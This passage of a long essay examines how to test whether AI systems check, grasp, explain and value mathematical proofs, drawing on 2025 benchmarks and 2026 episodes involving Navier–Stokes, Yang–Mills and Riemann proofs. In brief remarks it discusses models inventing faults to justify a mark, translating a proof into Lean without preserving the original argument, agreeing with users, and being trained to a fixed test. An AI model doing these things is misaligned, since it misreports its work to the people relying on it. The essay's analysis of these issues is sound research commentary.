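To test whether a reader has grasped the proof, the examiner could ask whether adding 1 instead of subtracting it would prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It would not, because if the list contains only 5, the new number is 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is 3 × 7, and both of those primes leave a remainder of 3. There are infinitely many primes that leave a remainder of 1, but proving it takes a different argument. A reader who has checked every line without noticing which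 step needs the subtraction will probably say that the changed proof still works.

To test whether a reader can use the proof, the examiner could ask them to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 6. A strong mathematician could do this without having read the original proof, so the examiner should also ask a comparable group that has seen only the theorem, and attribute any difference in results to having read the proof. The examiner should test separately whether the reader can explain the proof, by having them teach it to someone else and then questioning that person. All these variations are in textbooks, so a test for a machine would need newer proofs.

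### How well people check proofs

Students are poor at checking proofs. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, asked eight undergraduates to judge four attempted proofs of one theorem. At first 46% of their judgements were right, about what guessing would produce. After they went back over the arguments in an interview, 81% were right. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) found in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* that students understood proofs better after a short lesson in explaining each line to themselves. So a low score may reflect careless reading more than lack of ability.

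Research mathematicians do much better, but they don't always agree on what counts as a valid proof. For *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis and colleagues (2013) showed 109 of them a short argument that the integral of 1/*x* is the natural logarithm of *x*. The usual rule for integrating *x*^*k* involves dividing by *k* + 1, so it fails when *k* is −1. The argument gets round this by choosing the constant of integration so that the rule gives

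(*x*^(*k*+1) − 1)/(*k* + 1)

and then letting *k* approach −1. For *x* = 2 and *k* = −0.99 this is 0.6956, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.6931. The doubtful step is the assumption that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. That is true here, but the argument doesn't justify it.

About 27% of the mathematicians called the argument valid, and the rest called it invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds when the researchers showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised, so they had accepted it because they were willing to leave more to the reader, not because they had overlooked the gap. We can't tell from one argument how often mathematicians disagree, and this one was a borderline case because its conclusion is true and an expert can fill the gap. But a machine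 that disagrees with a human marker about such a proof has not necessarily made a mistake.

Professional readers also judge a proof by how it is written, but machines have made this clue less useful. Terence Tao said in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer who emphasised the wrong things. An expert could therefore reject many bad proofs after a page or two. Language models can write a wrong proof in the style of a good mathematician, and somebody then has to find the error.

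### How well models mark proofs

For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck and colleagues had people grade more than 5,000 proofs written by language models, then had models judge whether proofs were correct. Human judges were right about 90% of the time, and the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right about 85% of the time. By mid-2025, then, a model could grade proofs for competition problems nearly as well as a trained person.

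*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong et al., 2025) describes IMO-Bench, which includes 1,000 human-graded solutions that a model has to sort into four grades from incorrect to correct. The best model chose the human grade only about 54% of the time. Choosing among four grades is harder than choosing between two, and the model had neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme. When the researchers gave both to an automatic marker, its average scores for a range of models correlated with the human averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

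A marker can get averages right and individual proofs wrong because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If it gives half the proofs one point too many and the other half one point too few, every mark is wrong but the average is exact. Such a marker is useful for ranking ten models, but not for deciding whether a particular proof is correct.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek noted that a model trained only to predict marks could also learn to give a faulty proof the right mark while inventing the faults. DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real. The second model's average quality rating for the marking model's comments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the marks did not change. A tester should therefore ask for the location of the error as well as the verdict.

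These figures come from 2025 models and from proofs short enough for an examination or competition. Three episodes in autumn 2026 involved better models and much longer proofs, but none was a controlled test.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as a paper and as Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the code does not check the argument in OpenAI's paper. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the researchers noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it.

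In their simplest example, the theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. Astra returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound. When the only goal is code that compiles, a model has no reason to preserve a mistake, or even a correct argument if it finds an easier one.

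The first mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns a lemma about how smooth the solution of an auxiliary equation is. To bound the first *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code uses *m* + 5. Both proofs split the input into waves, one for each pair of whole-number frequencies. If *r* is the distance of such a pair from zero, each extra derivative of the input divides the bound on that wave by about *r*, and solving the equation can multiply the wave's size by about *r*. With four extra derivatives, the bound on each wave is therefore about 1/*r*³. The number of waves at distance *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so their bounds add up to about 1/*r*², and the total over all distances is finite. A fifth extra derivative only makes the sum converge faster. By this reckoning the paper's stronger claim is also correct, but Lean has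 not checked it.

The other mismatch is larger. The paper bounds the effect of pressure using a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean code uses a version that is easier to prove, takes an extra derivative to compensate, and reaches a different bound that can't simply be converted into the paper's. This is probably because Lean's library lacks the published theorem.

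Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the paper is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore as secure as it was before. But a mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the paper has to check it herself or find a version of it in the code.

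The team also asked Astra about both passages. It spent a little over three minutes on each and described the same mismatches. But each question named the passage and said that the team was concerned about a faulty translation, so a model that tended to agree with its users would also have reported a problem. To find out whether Astra can detect mistranslations, the team could ask the same question about twenty lemmas, ten of them translated faithfully, and count the false alarms.

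They also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity that might arise in translating mathematical prose. That limit covers all possible texts, so, like Turing's, it does little to settle whether a program can compare two particular lemmas.

### A million lines about Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. Another Millennium Prize Problem is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a mass gap, which means that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the theory exists. It gave the work to five physicists, led by David Gross, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit.

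On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Mint reports that its members had checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying text, which ran to 1,147 pages. This division of labour was sensible. Lean had checked the steps, so the physicists had to make sure that it had checked them for the right statement. They could approve the proof without having followed it in any of the three senses.

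Woit thinks the statement was the problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also proves further properties of the result, such as the mass gap. Weak existence comes from an argument that a series of approximations must have a limit, without saying much about the limit. Similarly, from any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one can choose an infinite sublist that settles down to a single value, without knowing what that value is. According to Woit, OpenAI proved existence only in this weak sense, so it was extremely misleading to call the result part of the prize problem. The committee judged that the proof had met the first of the prize problem's two requirements. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, called it a "very important milestone".

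One could settle this disagreement without reading all 1,147 pages by comparing the properties that the Lean theorem establishes with those that the official description requires. The committee later released the full text, and Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that its assessments of the Yang–Mills material mainly check that the text and the Lean code make the same claims. Within hours of the code's release, other groups had started using AI agents to derive explanations from it. One could test whether those explanations are any good by asking physicists to read one and answer questions about the proof.

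### Nine hundred and forty pages by hand

In the third episode, a person wrote the proof and AI models helped people check it. Alessandro Masullo had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Masullo's 940-page draft, a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems, "identified with the assistance of different AI models" (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

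Brian Conrad, Masullo's former supervisor, had been reading the draft for months. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Conrad called the proof credible and without major gaps. Vakil gave no details of the problems that the models reported in an afternoon, so we don't know whether Conrad had missed them. They might have been slips that he already knew about, serious errors or false alarms. Masullo said that the draft was not fit for submission. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that page 522 still contained a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros.

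The speed still matters, because nobody can check research mathematics at about two pages a minute, the rate needed to read 940 pages in eight hours. If even a few of the reports were right, the models made possible an early check that no journal could have arranged. But that would be evidence only about checking. Vakil took no position on whether Masullo's strategy was correct. Whether a strategy survives depends on whether somebody can repair its errors, not on how many there are.

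### What people want from a proof

Philosophers were already arguing about unreadable proofs in the 1970s, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. Nobody could go through all of the computer's part. Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, held that mathematicians expect to be able to survey a proof, meaning that a person can go through all of it.

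Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, who first convinced his colleagues with ordinary proofs. Later he began to say that some proofs were too long to include but that he had verified them himself. His reputation was so high that his colleagues accepted these results too, under the heading "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that accepting the computer's work was similar. In his view, calling its result a theorem changes what "proof" means, because our belief then rests partly on an experiment with a machine.

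Paul Teller (1980) replied in *Computer Proof* that surveying is a way to find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, Appel and Haken changed only the method of checking. Most mathematicians seem to have come to accept something like Teller's view. Live Science reports that a simpler computer-assisted proof appeared in 1997 and a formal one in 2005. It quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that people were very upset at first but the theorem is now in textbooks. A formal proof is better than Simon's word because anyone can run it through a checker that somebody else wrote.

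William Thurston (1994) thought both sides had misread the controversy. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he wrote that it reflected a desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He judged mathematicians' progress by whether people came to think more clearly about mathematics, rather than by the number of theorems proved.

Thurston had learned this from his own career. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some were advising students to avoid it because Thurston was solving its open problems. His papers, written in the conventional style, did little to show how he thought. A run of correct proofs can therefore leave a field with fewer people who understand it, and a machine could cause this much faster than Thurston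 did. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, Thurston spent much more time teaching people his way of thinking.

Avigad agrees that mathematicians want understanding, but he argues that a theory of it should be a theory of abilities. One of his examples is the theorem that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. We can check this by multiplying out:

(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)².

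That proves the result but seems like a lucky accident. The other proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *b*i, where i² = −1. Each has a norm, *a*² + *b*², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. So to write 5 × 13 as a sum of two squares, we multiply 2 + i, whose norm is 5, by 3 + 2i, whose norm is 13. The product is 4 + 7i, and 4² + 7² = 65. Replacing 3 + 2i with 3 − 2i, which also has norm 13, gives 8 − i, and 8² + 1² = 65 too. A reader of the second proof can therefore see why 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways. Changing the sign of *d* in the first proof gives the same result, but nothing in that proof suggests trying it.

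This approach makes Thurston's complaint easier to test. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes James Maynard of Oxford as saying that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting, but that for now "the paper doesn't teach us much". Both believed the proof was correct. If they are right that readers learn little from the paper, specialists who study it for a week should do little better on related problems than specialists who know only the theorem.

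Tao describes proofs as more or less "digested". According to Torres, on 20 November he ranked three AI-assisted results from most to least digested: a readable proof about the Euler equations, a readable but incomplete one about Navier–Stokes, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which existed only in Lean. The term is helpful because people can come to understand a proof better over time. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that researchers soon began to develop shorter and more accessible versions of the Riemann proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł as saying that the question in mathematics is "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". His criticism may apply only to the proof as it stood in November 2026.

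Buzzard points out that human proofs can also be too much for one person to understand. A paper may have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. This is a good answer to the demand that a single person survey the whole proof. It is a weaker defence of a machine's proof, because in Buzzard's example at least one person can explain each part.

### Which kind of understanding machines are supposed to lack

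In September 2025 the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He said of generative AI, "It is doing mathematics so well without any understanding of mathematics" (Harris, 2025, *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*). Many people have said something similar. Taken literally, the remark means that generative AI has none of the three abilities.

The best models of 2025 were only slightly worse than people at telling correct competition proofs from incorrect ones. However, of the abilities involved in following a proof, checking is the weakest evidence of understanding. Lean checks every step of a formal proof almost infallibly, and nobody thinks that Lean understands mathematics. Ordinary proofs are different because the reader has to fill in what the author left out, which often requires knowing where the argument is going. A model that locates real errors in ordinary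 proofs without inventing others has probably grasped at least some of the strategy.

The Navier–Stokes code is better evidence of grasping a proof, although people usually cite it as an embarrassment for OpenAI. One step relied on a theorem that was hard to formalise. OpenAI's system replaced that step with a different argument, got a different bound, and still completed the proof. If a graduate student did this, her supervisor would assume that she knew what the bound was for. But Lean rejects every invalid step, so the system might have tried replacements until one worked. A researcher could test this by changing an estimate in an unfamiliar proof and asking the system, without access to Lean, which later steps will fail and why. A system that had succeeded by trial and error should do badly.

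The evidence on whether machines can use a proof is mixed. The agents extended the layered construction of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Claude helped extend Stepanov's method to a setting where it had not worked before. People contributed to both, but the results still suggest that machines can apply an existing argument to a new problem. They have done much worse at explaining proofs, if Maynard and Gómez-Serrano are right about the Navier–Stokes paper. That paper is weak evidence that they can't explain proofs, though, because OpenAI was racing to announce a result and may not have tried hard to make the proof readable. A fair test would give one group of graduate students a model's 20-page account of a recent proof and another group an expert's account of the same length, then ask both groups Mejía-Ramos's questions.

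He may have meant something else, such as the feeling of insight that Avigad says a good proof gives even experts. None of these tests can detect that feeling in a machine or a student. But if machines can check, grasp, apply and explain proofs as well as people do, and lack only the feeling, then lacking understanding in this sense gives us no reason to expect them to fail at any particular piece of mathematics.

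## Judging the value of mathematical work

A mathematical result can be correct, new and fully understood, yet be one that no mathematician would want. For example, multiplying two random 50-digit numbers gives an equation that almost certainly nobody has written down before. Lean can prove it in a moment, and anyone who knows long multiplication can follow the working. Terence Tao gives a similar example in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for 'Good' Mathematics?*, where he says that one can keep computing digits of pi but at some point stops learning anything. He adds that mathematicians have to choose even among true statements, because time, attention and money are limited.

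### Tao's 21 qualities

Tao (2007), in *What is good mathematics?*, gave an open-ended list of 21 things that people might mean by "good mathematics". Twelve are things a mathematician can do well: problem solving, technique, theory, insight, discovery, application, exposition, teaching, vision, taste, public relations, and "meta-mathematics", which covers the foundations, history and practice of the subject. The other nine describe the work itself, which can be rigorous, beautiful, elegant, creative, useful, strong, deep, intuitive or definitive.

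Lean can certify only one of these qualities, rigour. Tao notes that most of the others are somewhat subjective.

He concluded that mathematical quality is high-dimensional and has no "obvious canonical total ordering". A total ordering would rank any two pieces of work, and it would be canonical if everyone had reason to accept it over the alternatives. Mathematicians give the qualities different weights, partly because fields have different needs. One field may need a theory to organise its disordered results, while another needs solutions to its pressing problems. Each field also tends to attract people with similar tastes.

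The weights can decide which work ranks higher. Suppose judges score two pieces of work out of 10 on three qualities:

| | Depth | Clarity | Usefulness | Total with equal weights | Score with weights 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work A | 9 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 7.2 |
| Work B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 | 5.45 |

The judges agree on all six scores but can still disagree about which work is better if they weight depth, clarity and usefulness differently. If clarity and usefulness have equal weight, A ranks first when depth has more than about 47% of the total weight.

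Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A third work that scored 9, 7 and 6 would be at least as good as A and B on every quality and better than each on at least one, so it would rank first under any positive weights. This comparison needs only an ordinal scale for each quality, which ranks the works without measuring how far apart they are.

As the list of qualities gets longer, it becomes rarer for one work to beat another on all of them. If the qualities were unrelated and there were no ties, this would happen a quarter of the time with three qualities and about once in a million times with 21. But Tao thinks the qualities are related, and he tells the history of one theorem to show how.

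### What followed from Szemerédi's theorem

An arithmetic progression is an evenly spaced list of numbers, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. In 1936 Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers, even one in a million, contains progressions of every finite length. Endre Szemerédi proved this in 1975. Tao calls the proof remarkably intricate and hard to understand, so a judge at the time might have given it scores similar to work A's.

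One of Szemerédi's tools, the regularity lemma, approximates any very large network by a simple model. Other people found many unexpected uses for the lemma in graph theory and computer science. Hillel Furstenberg then proved Szemerédi's theorem again using ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of moving systems, and his method led to results that still had no elementary proof in 2007. Timothy Gowers found another proof, which gave much better numerical bounds, and several other people developed one using hypergraphs. The primes thin out too much for Szemerédi's theorem to apply to them directly, but Ben Green and Tao drew on several of these approaches to prove that the primes contain progressions of every length.

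Green and Tao also used a construction from a paper that had an error in another part. Its authors had retracted the paper and later repaired it. An incorrect paper can therefore be more valuable than thousands of correct ones.

Tao concluded that a result's value depends partly on how it fits with other good mathematics, including work that doesn't exist yet. He had noticed that work that is good in one sense tends to lead to work that is good in others, and he tentatively conjectured that there may be a universal notion of quality. He later told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians with different values do converge, but that it may take time. Eventual agreement is of little help to anyone who has to judge a machine's theorem now. Tao also chose a famous success as his example, and a theorem that led nowhere would have been less encouraging.

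Suppose a machine had certified Szemerédi's theorem in 1974 without producing a proof that people could read. The certificate would still have had some value, because Green and Tao use the theorem itself as a step in their proof. But mathematicians would not have had the regularity lemma until somebody extracted it from the code or invented it independently.

### Is proving the hard part?

David Bessis proved a classical conjecture about groups of reflections, then left research and founded a machine-learning company. In his 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, he discusses what he considers his second-best result, Theorem 0.5 in an old preprint. Its proof takes a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory, and the exact statement was also easy to write down. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like Theorem 0.5" and finding the definitions that would make it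 easy to express.

David never submitted the preprint to a journal, but other papers have cited it dozens of times, and a 700-page book uses its language. One of its definitions was also key to his proof of the conjecture. He describes the David who solved the conjecture and got the credit as a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

This is good evidence that proving is sometimes the easy part. But it is one man's account of his own work, and he says research isn't always like that. The Erdős–Turán conjecture was easy to state and took almost 40 years to prove. His definitions are also well regarded partly because they helped prove a famous conjecture, so it is hard to value definitions and proofs separately.

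Another of his stories weakens the case that machines would be bad at inventing definitions. Soon after inventing his best definition, he discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics. He thinks a good language model might have noticed the similarity and found the definition before he did. If some of the best new definitions are equivalent to existing constructions in other branches, a machine that has read widely across mathematics has an advantage in finding them.

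The number theorist Ken Ono said in Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?* that mathematicians would never be obsolete, because "an AI doesn't know how to generate good questions". He meant questions that drive a theory, which are often small steps towards something larger. A researcher might ask 30 of them over 20 or 30 years. Perhaps nine out of ten such ideas turn out to be dumb, but even those rule something out.

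Ono made this remark in 2025, at the meeting where he and others wrote the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, so it is not evidence about the models of late 2026. In the same interview he described formulas that detect primes without factorising. The first hints of the pattern came from computers, and he and his colleagues then proved that there are infinitely many such formulas. Computer output had apparently led to a good question, even if it took a mathematician to recognise it.

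The mathematical physicist John Baez was more cautious, writing in Azimuth's *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026) in June 2026 that language models had not shown much ability to invent new theories. He thought it was too early to assume either that they soon would or that they wouldn't. That month, The Washington Post (2026) quoted OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as saying that the models "don't have broader agendas", whereas he tries to solve a problem as part of a wider programme. His remark carries some weight because, as an OpenAI employee, he had no commercial reason to play the models down.

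Failed attempts can also be valuable. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Tao compared open problems to lighthouses in an October lecture, because they guide exploration but are not the destination. He argued that what people learn from failed attempts can be worth more than the solution. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example from when he was about 11 and trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote out the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and took differences repeatedly, getting 7, 19, 37, 61, then 12, 18, 24, then 6, 6. He found that doing this *n* times to the *n*th powers always leaves *n*!, the product of the numbers from 1 to *n*. He made no progress on the theorem, but says he learned a lot.

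### Machine ideas that people have used

The clearest case of mathematicians using a machine's idea came after the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026), a panel recorded in July, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that people used techniques from the disproof to settle the sum-product problem a week later.

That problem asks whether a large set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. The numbers from 1 to 10 have 19 different sums when added in pairs (allowing a number to pair with itself) and 42 different products. The first ten powers of 2 have 55 different sums but 19 different products. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that for a set of *n* numbers, the larger of the two counts is always close to *n*² in order of magnitude. Kontorovich said that the conjecture turned out to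 be false.

Tao's list counts a method as useful if people will use it repeatedly in later work. The machine's unit distance method was first reused within a week, but it was people who noticed that it applied to the other problem. This shows that a machine can produce a technique worth reusing, but gives little evidence about whether it can choose a research direction.

The October release is harder to interpret. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes", but completing a programme is different from devising one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) predicted that mathematicians would need years to work out what the breakthroughs were. It also says OpenAI posed the problems to its agents, so the release is evidence about proving, not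 about coming up with conjectures.

Examples of machine-made definitions that mathematicians have adopted are much harder to find. In early 2026 the company Math Inc used AI to translate Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on sphere packing into about 200,000 lines of Lean. According to Bessis, the code was correct, but nobody used it because it offered no clear definitions to build on. Kontorovich calls the missing work "canonization", which means turning a one-off formal proof into general, reusable library mathematics. In spring, Bessis thought the best models could barely do this, but such judgements about AI have tended to become outdated quickly.

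### Panels, journals and later use

Expert panels are the quickest way to judge the value of mathematical work. Epoch AI relied on mathematicians, particularly its editorial board, to sort its collection of unsolved problems into tiers of significance, so if a machine solves a problem, its tier is already on record. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the collection, explains that earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems had been hard to put in context because it was unclear whether the problems were significant or how hard people had tried to solve them.

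These tiers rate the problem, not its solution, so an unreadable proof that settles a top-tier problem gets the same credit as one that opens up a new field. Ratings also depend on the panel members' tastes, and members can change their minds. Kontorovich told the July panel that he had dismissed some results as uninteresting and later realised that they were amazing breakthroughs. Ravi Vakil said on the same panel that no theorem deserves "a 3.5 on the scale", but also that mathematicians from different countries can hear a new theorem and agree that it is amazing. Having ten mathematicians independently rank the same 20 results would show how often they agree. It also matters who picks the judges. OpenAI chose the mathematicians who first commented on the unit distance result, so their praise is weaker evidence than the same praise from an independent panel.

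Journals usually take months or years to accept a paper. When Thomas Hales proved a conjecture about packing spheres in three-dimensional space, the referees spent years on the proof and still could not certify all of it. Journals also favour theorems. Bessis jokes that in his profession "definitions are worth zero points". If journal acceptance is the measure, his own preprint has no value, because he never submitted it. Machines are now adding to the delay. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study expects them to put journals under immense strain, and Vakil says he won't check the AI proofs that strangers send him.

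Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that universities stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of a mathematician's ability and rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. A similar approach would work for a machine. An examiner could ask it why it chose one definition over another, and what it would try next if a lemma turned out to be false.

Later use by other people comes closest to what Tao means by value, but it can take longest to appear, more than a century in the case of the zeta function. Counting citations is a poor shortcut. A mathematician's h-index is the largest number h for which she has h papers with at least h citations each. Kontorovich said that there are Fields medallists with an h-index of "four or something", and called such numbers completely meaningless in mathematics. Citation counts also favour crowded fields, and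 a company that releases hundreds of papers in a day could make them all cite each other.

It would be better to count only uses of a result by people with no connection to the machine's developer, in work they could not easily have done without it. The sum-product result seems to qualify. It also shows that later use doesn't always take decades, so a lack of use after five years would be weak evidence against a result's value.

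### Do the standards move?

Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (April 2025) said that mathematicians' careers depend on which theorems they can prove, and how many. Seventeen months later, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists published a letter calling problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, as The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports. People who expect machines to soon surpass us see a pattern in which, whenever a machine meets a standard, somebody says that standard was never the important one. Bessis admits that his position "looks like an excuse".

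Mathematicians have a good defence, because they said all this before machines could prove anything interesting. William Thurston argued in 1994 that the purpose of proofs is understanding, and Tao's list dates from 2007. Vakil says that mathematicians have always valued understanding and that only the proxies for it have changed.

But mathematicians did not reward the same things they said they valued. G. H. Hardy dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds", and Bessis thinks the profession still mostly gives its best jobs to the people who prove the hardest theorems. Mathematicians who give a machine little credit for a deep but unreadable theorem should be willing to give a colleague equally little credit for the same kind of theorem.

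Mathematicians can also have a sound reason to stop relying on a proxy. Bessis argues that proving is so difficult for people that they could hardly settle a big conjecture without inventing new concepts. A proof was therefore good evidence of new concepts. If a machine can do without them, its proof is weaker evidence, and mathematicians who still want new concepts have to look for them differently. But the absence of new concepts has to be shown for each result, and the unit distance proof evidently did contain ideas that people could use.

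Fixing the criteria in advance would settle much of this. Months before Alpöge announced his proof, Bessis imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and urged mathematicians to say beforehand whatever they would want to say afterwards. This makes his objections harder to dismiss as improvised, but he never said what a machine would have to do to satisfy him. He proposed a Mathematical Intelligence Scale, similar to the levels for self-driving cars, but left the levels undefined and wanted the top ones to seem out of reach, which would let the standards move indefinitely.

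Tao's list works better as a commitment made in advance, though he didn't intend it as one. It counts an unexpected and intriguing counterexample as good discovery, and a method that others reuse as useful mathematics. The machine's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which came 19 years after the list was published, is good mathematics by that standard in at least one respect, and probably two.

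One weakness of a fixed standard is that developers can train for it. Vakil says current systems can improve at anything for which there are enough examples. Test organisers should therefore publish the procedure and the pass mark but choose new material each time. Critics could set a harder test the following year, as long as they let the earlier result stand.

One way to test Ono's claim about good questions would be to have a machine and a group of number theorists each submit 20 conjectures. An editor would rewrite all 40 in one style and publish them without identifying their sources. After five years, somebody would count how many conjectures from each source had been proved, refuted or built on by unconnected mathematicians. If the machine's conjectures did as well as the number theorists', it could ask good questions in Ono's sense, even if people had by then come to consider asking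 questions the easy part of mathematics.

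## Defining general and exceptional intelligence for people and machines

A machine that proved theorems, explained them and asked good questions would be an excellent mathematician. People who call such a machine exceptionally intelligent usually also mean that it would probably do well at a different job, as they might say of a clever colleague. Psychologists have tried to measure this general ability in people for more than a century.

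### What human tests measure

In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet developed a test of 30 short tasks, such as counting coins, comparing weights and remembering digits. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that its results predicted children's performance at school well. Around the same time, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common.

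The g factor summarises this tendency. Suppose a psychologist gives three tests to many people and calculates how closely the scores rise and fall together, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation is 0.56 between vocabulary and number series, 0.48 between vocabulary and mental rotation, and 0.42 between number series and mental rotation. She can reproduce these figures by assuming that each test reflects one common factor, g, to a different degree, called its loading. If the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for number series and 0.6 for mental rotation, multiplying any two gives the correlation between those tests (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). She can estimate each person's g from the three scores, giving the most weight to vocabulary. With more tests, no set of loadings fits every correlation exactly.

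This calculation doesn't show that g is a single thing in the brain. If each test drew on many small abilities, and different tests shared some of them, the scores would also be positively correlated. Many psychologists combine the two ideas in a hierarchy. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the dominant version, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which has g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

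The g factor also describes only differences between people. Nearly every healthy adult can remember having had a conversation yesterday, so this ability hardly affects how people rank against each other, but a machine may lack it completely.

### IQ is a rank

IQ was originally a ratio of ages, so a 10-year-old who did as well as a normal 12-year-old had an IQ of 12/10 × 100 = 120. That ratio makes little sense for adults, so testers now compare each person with a large group and scale the scores to follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15.

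| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above it | Expected number among 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 187 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 260,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,350 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion | 0.1 |

The world's population would have to be more than nine times larger for us to expect one person with an IQ of 200. If everyone alive took a perfect test, the top scorer would have an IQ of about 195, however clever she was. Real tests become unreliable well below that score. A publisher who tried a new test on 2,000 people would probably find no one above 160, so the highest scores are extrapolations.

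IQ scores also depend on the standard deviation chosen for the scale. Legg and Hutter say that a standard deviation of 25 is common in Europe, and on that scale a person with an IQ of 160 on a 15-point scale would have an IQ of 200 without being any cleverer. IQ is also an ordinal scale. Equal steps in IQ aren't equal steps in ability, because testers fit the scores to a bell curve.

A machine can't have an IQ in this sense because it isn't a member of the population. Adding machines to the population would not help much. As Legg and Hutter point out, some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and the distribution would keep changing as the technology improved. A machine's IQ would therefore fall as better machines were added, even if its own performance stayed the same.

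Someone could instead give a machine the test, count its correct answers and look up the IQ of a person with the same count. That is a legitimate way to report the machine's test score, but the score doesn't mean the same thing as a person's. A person's score is useful because it is evidence of how well they would do on tasks that aren't in the test. Legg and Hutter note that a machine made of separate programs for continuing number sequences, spotting patterns in shapes and solving verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else.

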